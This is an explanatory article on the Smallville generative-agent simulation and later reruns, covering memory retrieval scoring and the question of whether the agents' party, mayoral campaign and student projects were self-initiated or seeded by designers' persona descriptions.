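# Emergent plans and self-initiated activity in simulations of language-model agents

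## How a town of language-model agents works

A generative agent is a simulated character whose actions and speech come from a language model, a program trained to continue text. Each time the character must act, the simulation sends the model a short description of the character, its current situation and a few entries from a stored record of its experience. The model's reply becomes the character's next move. Researchers put many such characters into one game world, give each a job and some acquaintances, and let the simulation run. Within a day or two of game time, the characters pass on news, get to know one another and turn up at the same events. Proponents hope to use such towns to prototype online communities, test social theories and populate video games.

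*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced Smallville, the best-known of these towns. Older game characters mostly followed handwritten rules and could do nothing that the rules left out. Nobody scripted the days of Smallville's inhabitants, so when one of them pursued the same aim for two days running, it was unclear where the aim came from. It may have grown out of accumulated memories and conversations, or been in the designers' descriptions from the start. It may also have come from the part of the program that makes schedules, or from the model's tendency to continue a situation the way stories usually do. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the program does from moment to moment.

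### Smallville

The town has a cafe, a bar, a park, a school, a dormitory, shops and houses, drawn in the style of the life-simulation game The Sims. Twenty-five characters live there. The researchers described each character's occupation and relationships in one paragraph. John Lin, for example, is a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people. His description also covers his wife Mei, a professor; his son Eddy, who studies music theory; neighbours he likes; neighbours he knows of but has not met; and a colleague with whom he discusses local politics. The program splits this paragraph at the semicolons and stores each phrase as a memory that John has when the simulation begins.

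Agents begin with partial knowledge of the map. The program stores the town as a tree (the house contains the kitchen, the kitchen contains the stove), and each agent starts with its own copy of the branches for its home, workplace and usual shops. The copy grows as the agent explores, and the parts covering places it has left go out of date.

Users can intervene by talking to a character in a role such as news reporter, or by changing the state of an object. If a user sets fire to the stove of Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, she notices and goes to turn it off. Users can also speak as a character's "inner voice", which makes the model more likely to treat the words as an order.

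Park and colleagues ran the 25 characters for two game days on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, because access to GPT-4's API was still by invitation. The run took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars. Its results therefore come from a model that is now several generations old. The researchers expected better models to improve the agents without much change to the basic design of memory, planning and reflection.

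### Why everything has to go back into the prompt

A language model takes in the text of a request and produces a continuation. It does not change between requests and keeps no record of earlier ones. Chat products hide this by resending the earlier conversation with each new message.

Current commercial models work the same way. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide to its Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation history with each request. They can also write the model's earlier replies themselves, and the model continues from text it never produced. A newer option, still in beta, keeps the conversation on the company's servers, where a thread expires five minutes after its last request. The continuity still comes from the text, wherever it is stored.

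In a simulated town, for Isabella to want the same thing on Tuesday as she did on Monday, the program has to include Monday's wish in Tuesday's prompt.

The simplest remedy, pasting Isabella's whole history into every prompt, was not possible in 2023 because the history did not fit. Park and colleagues also found that a full record can distract the model. Summarizing the record did poorly as well. When they asked Isabella what she was passionate about and gave the model a summary of all her experiences, it gave a bland answer about collaborations, events and cleanliness in a cafe. When they replaced the summary with a few well-chosen memories, it talked about making people feel welcome and the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

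Some models now accept one or two million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) gives several reasons why agents still need a separate memory. Models tend to lose information from the middle of a long input, and rereading everything on every turn is slow and expensive. A memory must also handle facts that change. According to the paper, systems with near-perfect scores on recalling facts from a conversation can drop to 40–60% when they have to use the same facts in a task. A character in a town may therefore be able to repeat an invitation and still not go.

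### One time step: perceiving and storing

Smallville advances in small steps, and every character goes through the same loop at each step. Lead author Joon Sung Park considers the diagram of this loop the team's main technical contribution, according to *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

A server records each agent's location, current action, and any object it is using. At each step, the server sends each agent's memory a description of the other agents and objects within a preset visual range. The descriptions are plain sentences, saying for instance that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test while drinking coffee, or that the refrigerator is empty. The memory also records the agent's own actions.

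The program adds these sentences to the memory stream, a time-stamped list of what the agent has observed, concluded or planned. Each entry holds a description, the time it was created and the time the program last used it. When the program stores an entry, it also prompts the model to rate how poignant the event is on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is an event like brushing one's teeth and 10 is one like a break-up or a college acceptance. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8.

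### Retrieving

Retrieval selects a few memories to include in the next prompt. The program takes a query, which is a sentence about the current situation, and gives every entry in the stream three scores.

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. (The first preprint of the paper gave 0.99.)
- Importance is the rating from 1 to 10.
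- Relevance measures closeness of topic. The program converts the memory and the query into embeddings, long lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Texts on the same subject score near 1 and unrelated texts near 0.

These numbers run on different scales, so the program stretches each of them to fill the range from 0 to 1 across all the memories under comparison. A value *x* becomes (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest). The final score is a weighted sum:

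score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so a memory's score is a plain sum with a maximum of 3. The top-scoring memories go into the prompt until the space runs out.

Suppose Maria walks into the cafe and Isabella's stream contains only three memories. The memories resemble examples in the paper, but the hours, ratings and cosines in the table are invented. Each cell gives the raw value, then the rescaled one.

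| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party | 20 | 0.905 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 5 | 0.975 → 0.78 | 3 → 0.17 | 0.70 → 1 | 1.95 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |

The chemistry test has a recency of (0.975 − 0.905) / (0.995 − 0.905), or about 0.78, and an importance of (3 − 2) / (8 − 2), or 0.17. Its relevance is the highest of the three memories, so it becomes 1. If the prompt has room for two memories, it includes the test and the party but not the refrigerator. Using the preprint's decay factor of 0.99 would barely change the test's recency, to 0.77.

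If the same query comes up an hour later, the party's score rises from 1.80 to 2.80, ahead of the test at 2.17 and the refrigerator at 0. Recency is measured from the last retrieval, which was one hour ago for the party and the test and two hours ago for the refrigerator, so the party's recency goes from 0 to 1. Nothing about the party happened in that hour, but retrieving the memory once made it easier to retrieve again. In a real stream with hundreds of entries, many of them older than twenty hours, the gain would be smaller, but the score would still rise. An aim with a high importance rating is more likely to be retrieved again, whoever wrote it.

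The scheme has outlived the model it ran on. Sheverev and colleagues report that most retrieval-based memory systems still use it.

### Deciding whether to react, and acting

After retrieving memories, the program prompts the model to choose between continuing the current plan and reacting to what the agent has just observed. Agents don't react to most observations. For example, a painter who sees her own easel is unlikely to respond to it.

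*Generative Agents* gives the example of John Lin, who is home early from work and sees his son Eddy taking a short walk. The program runs two retrievals, one on John's relationship with Eddy and one on what Eddy is doing. It then summarizes the results: Eddy is John's son, is working on a music composition for a class, and likes to walk in the garden while thinking about music. The prompt contains the time, John's situation, the observation and this summary, and ends with the question of whether John should react and how. The model's answer was that John could ask Eddy about the composition.

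That prompt, like many others, begins with a paragraph about the character, which Park and colleagues call the summary description. It gives the character's name, age and traits, and summarizes what the memory stream contains about their core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress in life. The program rebuilds the paragraph at intervals, so it can change as new memories accumulate, and reuses it in between. Any details about the character's work therefore appear in the model's prompts many times in a game day.

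Because John has reacted, the program rewrites his plan from that minute on. It then generates the conversation one line at a time. John's opening line comes from a prompt containing his memories. Eddy perceives that line as an event like any other and may or may not respond. If he does, his reply comes from a separate prompt containing his own memories. The exchange continues until one of them ends it.

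The model describes each action in a sentence, which the program has to turn into movement. The program uses the agent's own copy of the map to prompt the model to pick the most suitable area, then the most suitable spot within it. For example, when Eddy takes a short walk, the model picks the garden of the Lin house. An ordinary path-finding routine then moves the figure there. If the action involves an object, the program prompts the model for the object's new state, so a coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". The server records the changes, and the next step begins.

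Two other components write to the same stream. The planning module prompts the model for a rough agenda for the day and breaks it into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. The reflection module prompts the model to draw general statements from stored memories and saves them as new memories. It ran two or three times per game day.

Counting only the steps above, John's one question to his son took at least six calls to the model: one to rate the observation, two to assemble the background, one to choose a reaction, one to redo the plan and one to write the line. The only information that passed between these calls was text that the program copied.

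### Why the source of a project matters

Smallville can easily seem to show that memory gives language models continuing goals. On its own, a model answers a prompt and stops. With a memory stream attached, it seems to be a person who is still preparing on the 13th for something she wants to happen on the 14th.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents of this kind in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They describe systems that repeatedly call a language model to pursue goals "specified in natural language" and kept in a form that people can read. They argue that such systems function as though they had beliefs and desires, and make and revise plans accordingly. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, a 2025 paper by the same two philosophers makes the stronger claim that leading theories of mind, taken together, imply that language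 agents plausibly do have beliefs and desires. The slides connect this claim to the question of whether such agents' interests matter morally.

Park and colleagues explain in a footnote that describing agents as doing things or going places is shorthand for readability, and that the behaviour does not imply genuine agency. Their goal was believability, the quality that makes an animated character seem to act of its own accord.

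Even if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's description is entirely correct, it doesn't establish where an agent's goal came from. A stored sentence may well function as a desire in the agent's behaviour, but "specified in natural language" leaves open who or what wrote it. If the designer wrote it, the agent's persistence shows that the program is good at carrying an instruction forward. If the sentence first appeared during the run and nobody supplied it, the origin of the goal also needs explaining.

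When studying a project in a town of language-model agents, it helps to ask who first mentioned it, what keeps repeating it to the model, and what happens when the repetition stops.

A seeded intention is an aim that a designer or user writes into an agent. Self-initiated activity is activity that no instruction, persona line or program step specified in advance. A single remark can combine the two. No one scripted John's question to Eddy or chose when he would ask it, but the composition he asked about was already in the description from which Eddy's daily plans start. In some later simulations, the aims are more clearly seeded. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) keeps the design of perceiving, storing, retrieving and planning, and gives every agent an explicit goal for a social event that the agents must host or attend.

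A persistent project is an aim that an agent keeps working towards across many separate model calls. The text of each call must include the aim or something from which the model can infer it. This can come from the agent's summary description, the day's plan, a retrieved memory, or another character who brings the subject up. If the same persona line appears in prompt after prompt, the persistence comes from the designer's text. If the aim recurs because neighbours keep mentioning it, interaction between the agents partly explains the persistence, even if a designer planted the first mention.

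Researchers can test what happens when the restating stops by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of the system. Smallville also produced accidental cases, because retrieval sometimes missed relevant memories. Tom Moreno had heard about Isabella's party and had arranged to discuss the election with her there. When an interviewer asked him about the party, he replied that he was not sure there was one, but that he needed to talk to Isabella about the election at it, "if one is happening". Retrieval had returned the arrangement but not the invitation, so the invitation did not affect his answer even though it was still in his memory stream.

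A project that continues after the line describing it is gone is harder to interpret than one that disappears. The agent might hold the aim independently of the missing text, but the model also fills gaps from its training. For example, one Smallville resident, Yuriko, described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist and the author of *Wealth of Nations*, though nothing in the town had given her reason to believe this. The model could likewise infer a likely ambition from a job title.

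## The view that the agents organized the party and the campaign themselves

During Smallville's two game days, Isabella Rodriguez held a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe and Sam Moore ran for mayor. Park and colleagues present both events as emergent, meaning that they arose from the agents' interactions and were not programmed. The researchers gave Isabella the wish to throw a party, and guests came. "We didn't design anything at a societal level," Joon Sung Park told Stanford HAI.

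The argument rests on the many ways the party could have failed. Isabella might not have acted on her wish, or might have forgotten to tell anyone. The agents she told might have forgotten too, or remembered and stayed at home. Those who wanted to go still had to be in the cafe at the right hour on the right day. No part of the program kept a guest list, and each agent's choices came from separate prompts that drew on its own memories. Park compared the outcome to falling dominoes, since a group of agents should behave believably if each one is believable. He was less surprised by the party than by single agents' ability to act like people on their own.

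### How the party came about

Isabella begins the simulation intending to hold a party from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14th. On the 13th she invites friends and customers she meets at the cafe or elsewhere, and she spends the afternoon decorating. When Maria Lopez, a student, regular customer and close friend, comes in, Isabella asks her to help decorate, and Maria agrees.

Maria has a crush on Klaus Mueller, who studies sociology at the same college. That night she invites him to go to the party with her, and he accepts. At 5 p.m. the next day, five agents, including Maria and Klaus, arrive at Hobbs Cafe.

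Course slides from Stanford show how a single sentence about a party can lead to specific actions and a reflection. In their example, Isabella's memory stream records that she is planning the party, ordering decorations and researching ideas. These memories lead to a plan to decorate the cafe later that afternoon, a trip to the grocery store for supplies, and a reflection that she enjoys organizing events and making people feel welcome.

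Other agents suggested that Isabella hold a Shakespeare reading at the party, or make it a professional networking event. She rarely said no, even when the ideas didn't suit her character. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests politely, made the agents too cooperative. If so, the fact that Maria agreed to Isabella's request and Klaus agreed to Maria's is weaker evidence of social decisions than it looks, because the model was inclined to agree to most things.

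### How the news of the campaign travelled

Sam Moore, an elderly neighbour of John Lin, starts the simulation knowing that he is running for mayor. He meets Tom Moreno at the grocery store and tells him. Tom asks why he is running, and Sam answers that he has been involved in local politics for years and wants to bring new ideas. Later that day, Tom discusses it with John, who has already heard the news from someone else. John asks whether Sam has a good chance, and Tom says he thinks so because Sam has been working hard in the community.

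Park and colleagues report that Sam's candidacy was widely discussed in the town, with some agents in favour and others undecided. The conversations they quote don't fit together very well. In one, Tom tells Isabella that he dislikes Sam and thinks he is out of touch. In another, a user posing as a reporter asks John who is running, and John replies that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam. The paper does not date these exchanges, and they may come from different moments or even different runs. If they come from the same run, either Tom changed his mind or John was mistaken about him.

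The news also became less definite as it spread. Sam told Tom outright that he was running, but Klaus told an interviewer only that Sam had "expressed interest" in running. Isabella knew of Sam's candidacy and added that he would make an announcement the next day, although she and Sam had never discussed one.

"Campaign" overstates what happened. Sam talked about his aim and other agents passed it on, but the paper describes no speech, canvassing or vote. The party required more coordination, because several agents had to do something together at a set time and place.

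### What the researchers counted

At the end of the two days, Park and colleagues asked all 25 agents whether they knew about a Valentine's Day party and who was running for mayor. The number who knew about the party had risen from one to thirteen (52%), and the number who knew about Sam's candidacy had risen from one to eight (32%).

For every agent that answered yes, the researchers then searched its memory stream for the conversation in which it had learned the news, and they found one each time. A model that tends to give agreeable answers might easily claim to know about a party when asked, and this check rules that out. It shows that the news did pass from agent to agent in conversation, and it is the best evidence the authors have.

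Twelve of the 24 agents besides Isabella heard about the party, and five of them came. The researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three said that something else had got in the way. One of these, the painter Rajiv Patel, was concentrating on an upcoming show and had no time for Valentine's Day plans. The other four said they were interested in going, but they had made no plan to attend.

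The third measurement concerns acquaintance. At the beginning and at the end, the researchers asked every agent whether it knew of each of the others. They counted a pair as connected if each knew of the other, and calculated the density of the network:

density = 2 × connected pairs / (agents × (agents − 1))

Density is the share of possible pairs that are connected. Twenty-five agents make 300 possible pairs, so the rise in density from 0.167 to 0.74 means that connected pairs increased from about 50 to about 222. The average agent went from four acquaintances to nearly eighteen.

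These ties can be very weak. Stored observations name the people an agent sees, so sharing a cafe for an afternoon may be enough to "know of" somebody. Other ties were more substantial. Klaus called Maria a close friend. Sam first met the photographer Latoya Williams while walking in the park, where she told him about a project, and when they met again he asked how it was going. The density figure counts these pairs the same as two agents who have barely met. The count itself is fairly reliable, though, since the researchers found that the model had made up six of 453 answers about knowing other agents.

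All of these numbers come from a single two-day run, with no matching run in which nobody received the idea of a party or a candidacy. The party happened in that run, but one run can't establish how often it would have failed, and the argument about breakable links depends most on that.

### Running the party again

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) report some of the missing runs in *Infected Smallville*. They used Isabella's party to test whether news of an epidemic would make simulated people avoid one another. They ran the town on GPT-4.1-mini, a newer model, and changed several parts of the program. The model had to answer in a fixed format, because invalid answers had been sending agents to default activities such as visiting the park. It also had to reason step by step in almost every call. When two agents met, the model rated from 0 to 10 how natural it would be for them to talk, and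 the program turned the rating into a probability.

On the night of February 13th, the program either let the agents plan the next day as usual or gave them a newspaper article before they planned. The article was about swine flu in three runs and about type 2 diabetes, which is not contagious, in another.

| Run | Agents who knew of the party | Agents at the cafe, 5–7 p.m. | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
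| Park and colleagues, 2023 | 13 | 5 | Party held |
| No news, run 1 | 13 | 8 | Party held |
| No news, run 2 | 12 | 6 | Party held |
| No news, run 3 | 13 | 8 | Party held |
| Swine flu, run 1 | 13 | 1 | Party held |
| Swine flu, run 2 | 8 | 2 | Isabella postponed it |
| Swine flu, run 3 | 11 | 1 | Isabella postponed it |
| Diabetes, one run | 13 | 7 | Party held |

The attendance column leaves out Isabella. The two visitors in the second flu run had come to the cafe for other reasons, and the one in the third had not heard that the party was off. Park and colleagues counted who knew about the party by interviewing agents after it, whereas Choi and colleagues inspected the agents' memories at 4:55 p.m., five minutes before it started.

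The party took place in all three ordinary runs, with about as many informed agents as in 2023 and somewhat more guests, so the 2023 result was not a fluke. The invitation also spread beyond the residents Isabella knew. The simulation's initial table of relationships lists nine of them, and agents outside that group made up 12 of the 22 attendances across the three runs.

The guest lists, however, were similar. Ayesha Khan, Giorgio Rossi, Klaus, Maria and Sam came to all three parties. Attendance would probably have varied more if it depended mainly on chance meetings. The overlap suggests that the starting conditions (who knows whom, who works or studies where, who has a crush on whom) determined much of the guest list.

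The flu runs best support the view that the agents did something of their own. Nobody told Isabella to postpone the party, but she did in two of the three runs. In the third run, she planned to tell her regular customers in person, and she explained the postponement to Eddy Lin when he came in that afternoon. In the run where she went ahead, thirteen agents knew about the party and one came. Maria, Sam and Giorgio helped with the preparations but stayed away because of the risk. After the diabetes article, Isabella still planned to hold the party and to use it to raise awareness of the disease. The model could therefore weigh the wish to hold a party against other things and give it up, rather than simply repeating it until 5 p.m.

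Still, the researchers' prompt pushed the model strongly in that direction. Besides giving it the article, they told it that a few of the character's neighbours had seemed unwell lately, asked how the news might affect the character's social interactions, and allowed it to remove activities from the schedule. The prompt for the ordinary runs also allowed removals, but the party was kept every time. The researchers supplied both the wish to hold the party and the reason to drop it, but the model decided which outweighed the other.

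### What the researchers had written in

In their abstract, Park and colleagues say the party began with a single idea that a user gave to one agent. The Stanford HAI article also says that the researchers suggested the party to one character. Others tend to leave out this suggestion when they retell the story. For example, Choi and colleagues, summarizing the original run, write that Isabella "decided to host" the party.

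According to the body of the 2023 paper, the researchers supplied more than one notion. They gave Isabella the intention to throw a party on a set day, with start and end times, and wrote Maria's crush on Klaus into her description. The abstract mentions agents asking each other out on dates, but the only date in the paper is Maria's with Klaus, which starts from that crush.

When people organize something together, much of the effort goes into finding an evening that suits everyone and agreeing on where to meet. Isabella's guests didn't have to do this. The party was already set for 5 to 7 on the 14th at Hobbs Cafe, and each agent only had to decide whether to go. Smallville showed that agents can tell each other about an appointment and keep it, which is easier than arranging one.

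Isabella's job also helped. She works at the counter of a cafe where many agents went for lunch, so potential guests kept walking up to her. She had a reason to mention the party, since nobody could attend without hearing of it. Sam had no such advantage. In the relationship table for the 2025 runs, he starts with ten acquaintances, one more than Isabella, yet in 2023 his news reached five fewer agents than hers. The number of people each agent knew at the start does not account for this difference, but where Isabella worked and what she had to say may.

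The invitations are the hardest item to classify because the 2023 paper prints John Lin's starting paragraph in full but not Isabella's. If hers said only that she wanted to hold a party, the model added the step of telling people about it, but if it also had her inviting people, the invitations were seeded along with the party. Park and colleagues count spreading the word, the decorating, the date and the arrivals among the things that the agent architecture initiated.

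By the second day, the prompts contained much of the project. The tutorial *Hands-on LLM-based Agents* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) prints Isabella's description from the day of the party. Under "current state", she is excited that the party is finally here and confident that it will be a great success. In the tutorial's example, the plan that the model writes from this description has her reviewing the final details at 7 a.m. In the 2025 runs, the model rewrote each agent's status every night. In one of the ordinary runs, Isabella's status for the 14th included continuing to invite customers and friends in person.

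So an invitation on the second day was partly a response to a written reminder to invite people. The model wrote the reminder, but based it on the previous day's status and notes, which can be traced to the sentence the researchers put in at the start.

The decorating is a better candidate for self-initiated activity. As far as the paper reports, the researchers did not mention decorations, but Isabella bought supplies and recruited a helper. Maria's invitation to Klaus falls in between. The researchers did not write that she would ask him, or when, but they had given her a secret crush on him and put her in a town with a Valentine's Day party, so inviting him was one of the most obvious next steps.

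For the campaign, the researchers wrote Sam's candidacy into his memory before the first morning. They also wrote some of the circumstances that helped the news spread. According to John's starting paragraph, he finds Sam kind and nice, has known him for a few years, and has a colleague, Tom, with whom he likes to discuss local politics. John and Tom work at the market, and Sam told Tom the news in a grocery store. John's description therefore already included the kind of conversation the two men had about the election. What they said was new, since John's question about Sam's chances and Tom's reason for rating them highly do not appear in John's paragraph.

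### A candidacy on command

In an example from Park and colleagues, a user speaking as John's inner voice told him, "You are going to run against Sam in the upcoming election." John decided to run and told his wife and son.

Nothing in John's starting paragraph suggests an interest in public office, but one sentence given to him in the middle of the run made him Sam's opponent. Sam had received the idea of running for mayor before the start. Someone who saw both residents announce their candidacies, but not the prompts, could not have known that they had been given the idea, or when. Since the idea came from prompts in both cases, neither candidacy is evidence that an agent can develop a political ambition.

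However, John then told Mei and Eddy about his candidacy, although the command did not mention them, and this supports the paper's claim. Isabella, Sam and John got their aims in slightly different ways, and all three began to talk about them to people they knew. Agents in this system appear to share whatever aim they are given. The paper does not report what happened to John's candidacy after the conversations with his family, so it is unclear whether his news would have spread as far as Sam's, or whether the agents who supported Sam would have had to choose between them.

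### What a seed leaves unexplained

Defenders of the emergent reading can accept everything in the preceding paragraphs. The seed explains why Isabella wanted a party, but not how Klaus, whom she did not know when the simulation began, came to be at her cafe at five o'clock the next day. An employee who organizes the office party at a manager's request has still organized it. Park and colleagues disclosed the seed, and they claim emergence for what followed: "spreading the word, decorating, asking each other out" and arriving. They also had some evidence that the program's parts contributed, since agents gave less believable interview answers when the researchers removed their access to memories, plans and reflections.

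This reply successfully answers the charge that the party was scripted. A script would have specified the guests and produced the party regardless of the news, but Choi and colleagues found that an article about flu could leave the cafe empty.

There is less support for the claim that the chain could have broken at any link, because invitations could spread by several routes. Isabella could invite anyone she met, and those she told could tell others. In the 2025 runs the residents held about 110 conversations on the 13th, and about 143 on the 14th when there was no alarming news. If Rajiv was busy, the party went on without him. In 2023, seven of the twelve invited agents stayed away and the party still took place. The party depended on only one link, the first, which was Isabella's intention to hold the party and mention it. The researchers had put that intention in place.

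The program also partly prompted the spread of the news. The researchers had built it so that any encounter could lead to a conversation, which gave an agent thinking about a party many occasions to mention it. They had not decided what anyone would say, however, and many details could still have gone differently.

The arrivals are harder to explain this way. A guest had to remember the invitation after the conversation ended, fit the party around work and studies, and walk to the cafe at the right time. Four agents in the 2023 run said they would have liked to come but never added the party to their plans. Five did, or at least acted as if they had, and neither Isabella's intention nor Maria's crush explains why those five came and the others didn't.

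## The view that persona descriptions supplied the projects

Smallville's agents also had quieter projects than the party and the candidacy. Eddy Lin, the music student, spent whole afternoons composing, and Klaus Mueller, another student, was writing a sociology paper on gentrification. According to the persona view, these ambitions were in their descriptions from the start, and the program kept copying them into new prompts. Someone who saw only the town on a screen might think the students had come up with the ambitions themselves.

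### Eddy's composition and Klaus's paper

The best evidence is the prompt for Eddy's plan for Wednesday, February 13th, which Park and colleagues print almost in full. It begins with his age, his traits ("friendly, outgoing, hospitable") and his studies in music theory and composition. It then says that he has a composition project for a class and is excited about the piece but "wants to dedicate more hours in the day to work on it". The plan the model generated includes four hours of work on the composition that afternoon. The prompt is enough to explain this, without supposing that the program has a musical ambition.

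It is less clear who wrote the sentence about more hours. The paper prints John's starting paragraph but not Eddy's, and the planning prompt opens with a summary description that the model helps to write. The program runs a separate retrieval for each part of that description (character, occupation and recent progress), and the model summarizes the results.

Eddy's prompt seems to follow that order. The sentences about his studies and his love of different musical styles match the paper's sample answer to the first retrieval. The class project fits the second, and the wish for more hours fits the third. The designers may have written the wish, or the model may have composed it from stored statements such as "Eddy is working on a new music composition". The third query is worded as if the character is making progress with something, which makes a sentence about a project more likely for any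 character.

The designers probably gave Eddy the composition project. In the paper's account of the Lin family's morning, he has already started the piece by breakfast, and no scene shows a teacher assigning it. He tells his father that it is due that week, but the planning prompt mentions no deadline, so the model may have added one.

The paper doesn't print Klaus's starting paragraph either, but it includes an interview with him. When the researchers asked him to introduce himself and to describe his occupation and interests, he used the words "the effects of gentrification in low-income communities" in all three answers. He mentioned gentrification again when they asked about his acquaintance Wolfgang, his plans for 10 p.m. and what inspired him. If he had come to the topic through reading and conversation, his wording would probably have varied more. The repetition suggests that the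 answers drew on one stored sentence, though it can't show who wrote it. Since the paper describes no moment at which Klaus chose his topic, the simplest explanation is that the designers wrote that sentence.

### How one line reaches the second day

Suppose that Eddy's starting paragraph did mention the composition. The line could then reach a prompt on the second day as follows.

1. Before the first morning, the line becomes one of Eddy's starting memories.
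2. The program retrieves the line for the summary description, because a phrase about coursework is close in topic to a query about Eddy's occupation. As with Isabella's party, each retrieval makes the next one easier.
3. The summary goes into the prompts for planning the day, deciding whether to react, opening a conversation, replying to someone and choosing where to go. Even when the model picks a place for Eddy's short walk, the prompt begins with a description of Eddy.
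4. The model schedules time for composing. Eddy's figure carries out the plan, and the program records his actions as new memories.
5. The next morning, the planning prompt contains both the summary and a recap of the previous day, and either of them can bring the composition back.

Conversations with other characters can also return a project to an agent's memory. Eddy tells John about the piece at breakfast, and John tells Mei after Eddy has left. When John asks about it again that afternoon, Eddy replies that he has been walking in the garden to get some inspiration, which adds the subject to his own memory again. In the 2025 reruns of Isabella's party, each agent's status was rewritten every night, so an aim had another way to carry over into the next day.

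After a simulated day, the designers' original phrase may hardly matter. If someone deleted it on the second morning, the query about Eddy's occupation would still find records of him composing. By then, his memory stream would hold mostly experiences, such as hours at the desk, a talk with his father, and a walk to clear his head, but all of them may go back to that one phrase. So a large number of later memories doesn't show that an agent has moved beyond its description.

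### How much a description can carry

Park later tested descriptions of real people. According to Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality?*, he thought simulating living people's personalities would be the real test, because Smallville's residents "had been programmed with particular personality traits".

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, region, education, political ideology and other characteristics. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for two hours about their life story and their views on current issues, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To create each agent, the researchers put one person's whole transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate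 that person. The agents had no town, neighbours or daily plans. In tasks with several steps, they also received short notes on what had happened so far.

Participants and agents then answered the same questions. They included 177 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and a standard personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games in which players decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. Since people don't answer consistently themselves, the participants repeated everything two weeks later, and the researchers used the result as a yardstick:

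normalized accuracy = agent's accuracy / participant's own consistency

On the survey, the agents matched 68.85% of the participants' answers. The participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when they took the survey again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 0.85. Random guessing would have matched about 27% of the answers.

The comparison most relevant to Smallville varied the description and kept the questions the same. Some agents received only the participant's age, gender, race and political ideology. Others received a paragraph the participant had written about their background and personality, which is close to the format of the Smallville descriptions. The table gives normalized scores from 2024 for the survey and the personality test. The figures for the games come from a later revision of the paper, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5,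 and are average errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Description in the prompt | Survey answers | Personality | Error in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four demographic facts | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Two-hour interview | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The interview clearly helped the agents answer the survey. Its advantage came mostly from the facts it contained, since a version reduced to bullet points still scored 0.83. Much of the transcript was also unnecessary, because agents given a random fifth of it scored 0.79, still well above those given the paragraph.

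The self-written paragraph did no better than four demographic facts on the survey, but much better on the personality test. This makes sense, because the researchers had asked participants to describe their personality, not their opinions on public spending or religion. A short description seems to help mainly with the things it mentions. By that reasoning, if the designers' paragraph for Eddy mentions a composition, the model will reliably produce a young man who composes, but the paragraph will be much less useful for predicting how he would vote.

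In the revision, Park, Zou and colleagues also examined how the model uses interviews to answer survey questions. The transcripts state the answer to about one survey item in ten and give some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the rest, the model has to rely on its general knowledge of people. When it received only demographic facts, its answers matched the actual person's 61% of the time and those of a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time. When it received both interviews and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the uninformed simulation 64% of the time. A thin description leaves the model close to its default character, so some of what looks like Klaus or Eddy may come from the model rather than from the designer or the agent's experience.

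The study is weaker evidence about projects. Its agents answered questions and made choices that the researchers put in front of them, and none had to begin anything or return to it the next day. Rich descriptions gave their worst results in the games, where agents at least had to act. In the revision, no kind of description predicted participants' choices better than guessing the average choice for each game, which gives an error of 0.28. The participants' own error between the two sessions was 0.21. The simulated players favoured the choices that earned the most money more than the real people did, and adding biography did not correct this. A model given an account of someone's life can therefore reproduce the person's opinions and still not choose as they would.

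### Changing the description and nothing else

*Generative Agents* did not test whether persona descriptions supplied the agents' projects. Its ablations left the personas unchanged. A researcher could test this by deleting any mention of gentrification from Klaus's description, leaving him a sociology student, and rerunning the simulation. If he still began a paper on gentrification, the deleted text would be unnecessary. If he wrote about something else, or wrote nothing, the text would look decisive. Removing the personas altogether would be a less precise test, because the agents would also lose their jobs and friendships.

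The nearest experiment on behaviour is in *Challenge of Realistic Personas in Social Network Simulations*, which simulated users of a social network, removed layers of polarizing identity from their descriptions, and tracked whom the agents connected with. After some of the removals, agents began to form ties across party lines and engage more with non-polarizing content, even though their descriptions still gave their political affiliation. Small changes to the persona significantly changed the outcome of the simulation. The researchers argue that very detailed personas make agents follow the description strictly where a human would reason about the situation.

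This result supports the persona view where the interview study is weakest, on what agents do, because forming a tie is an action. It also suggests caution about adding detail to make characters more lifelike, since the added detail may also act as instructions. However, choosing whom to follow on a network is a much smaller task than writing a paper, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether an agent would keep up an aim for days.

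### Can experience outgrow the seed?

Park and colleagues anticipated this problem. They write that the initial memories, taken from the phrases of the persona paragraph, "determine the agent's behavior". In the next sentence they call these phrases "initial starting points" and expect an agent's summary and behaviour to evolve as the memory stream fills with more records. The first statement could be true early in a simulation and the second later, but two game days may be too short to see the change.

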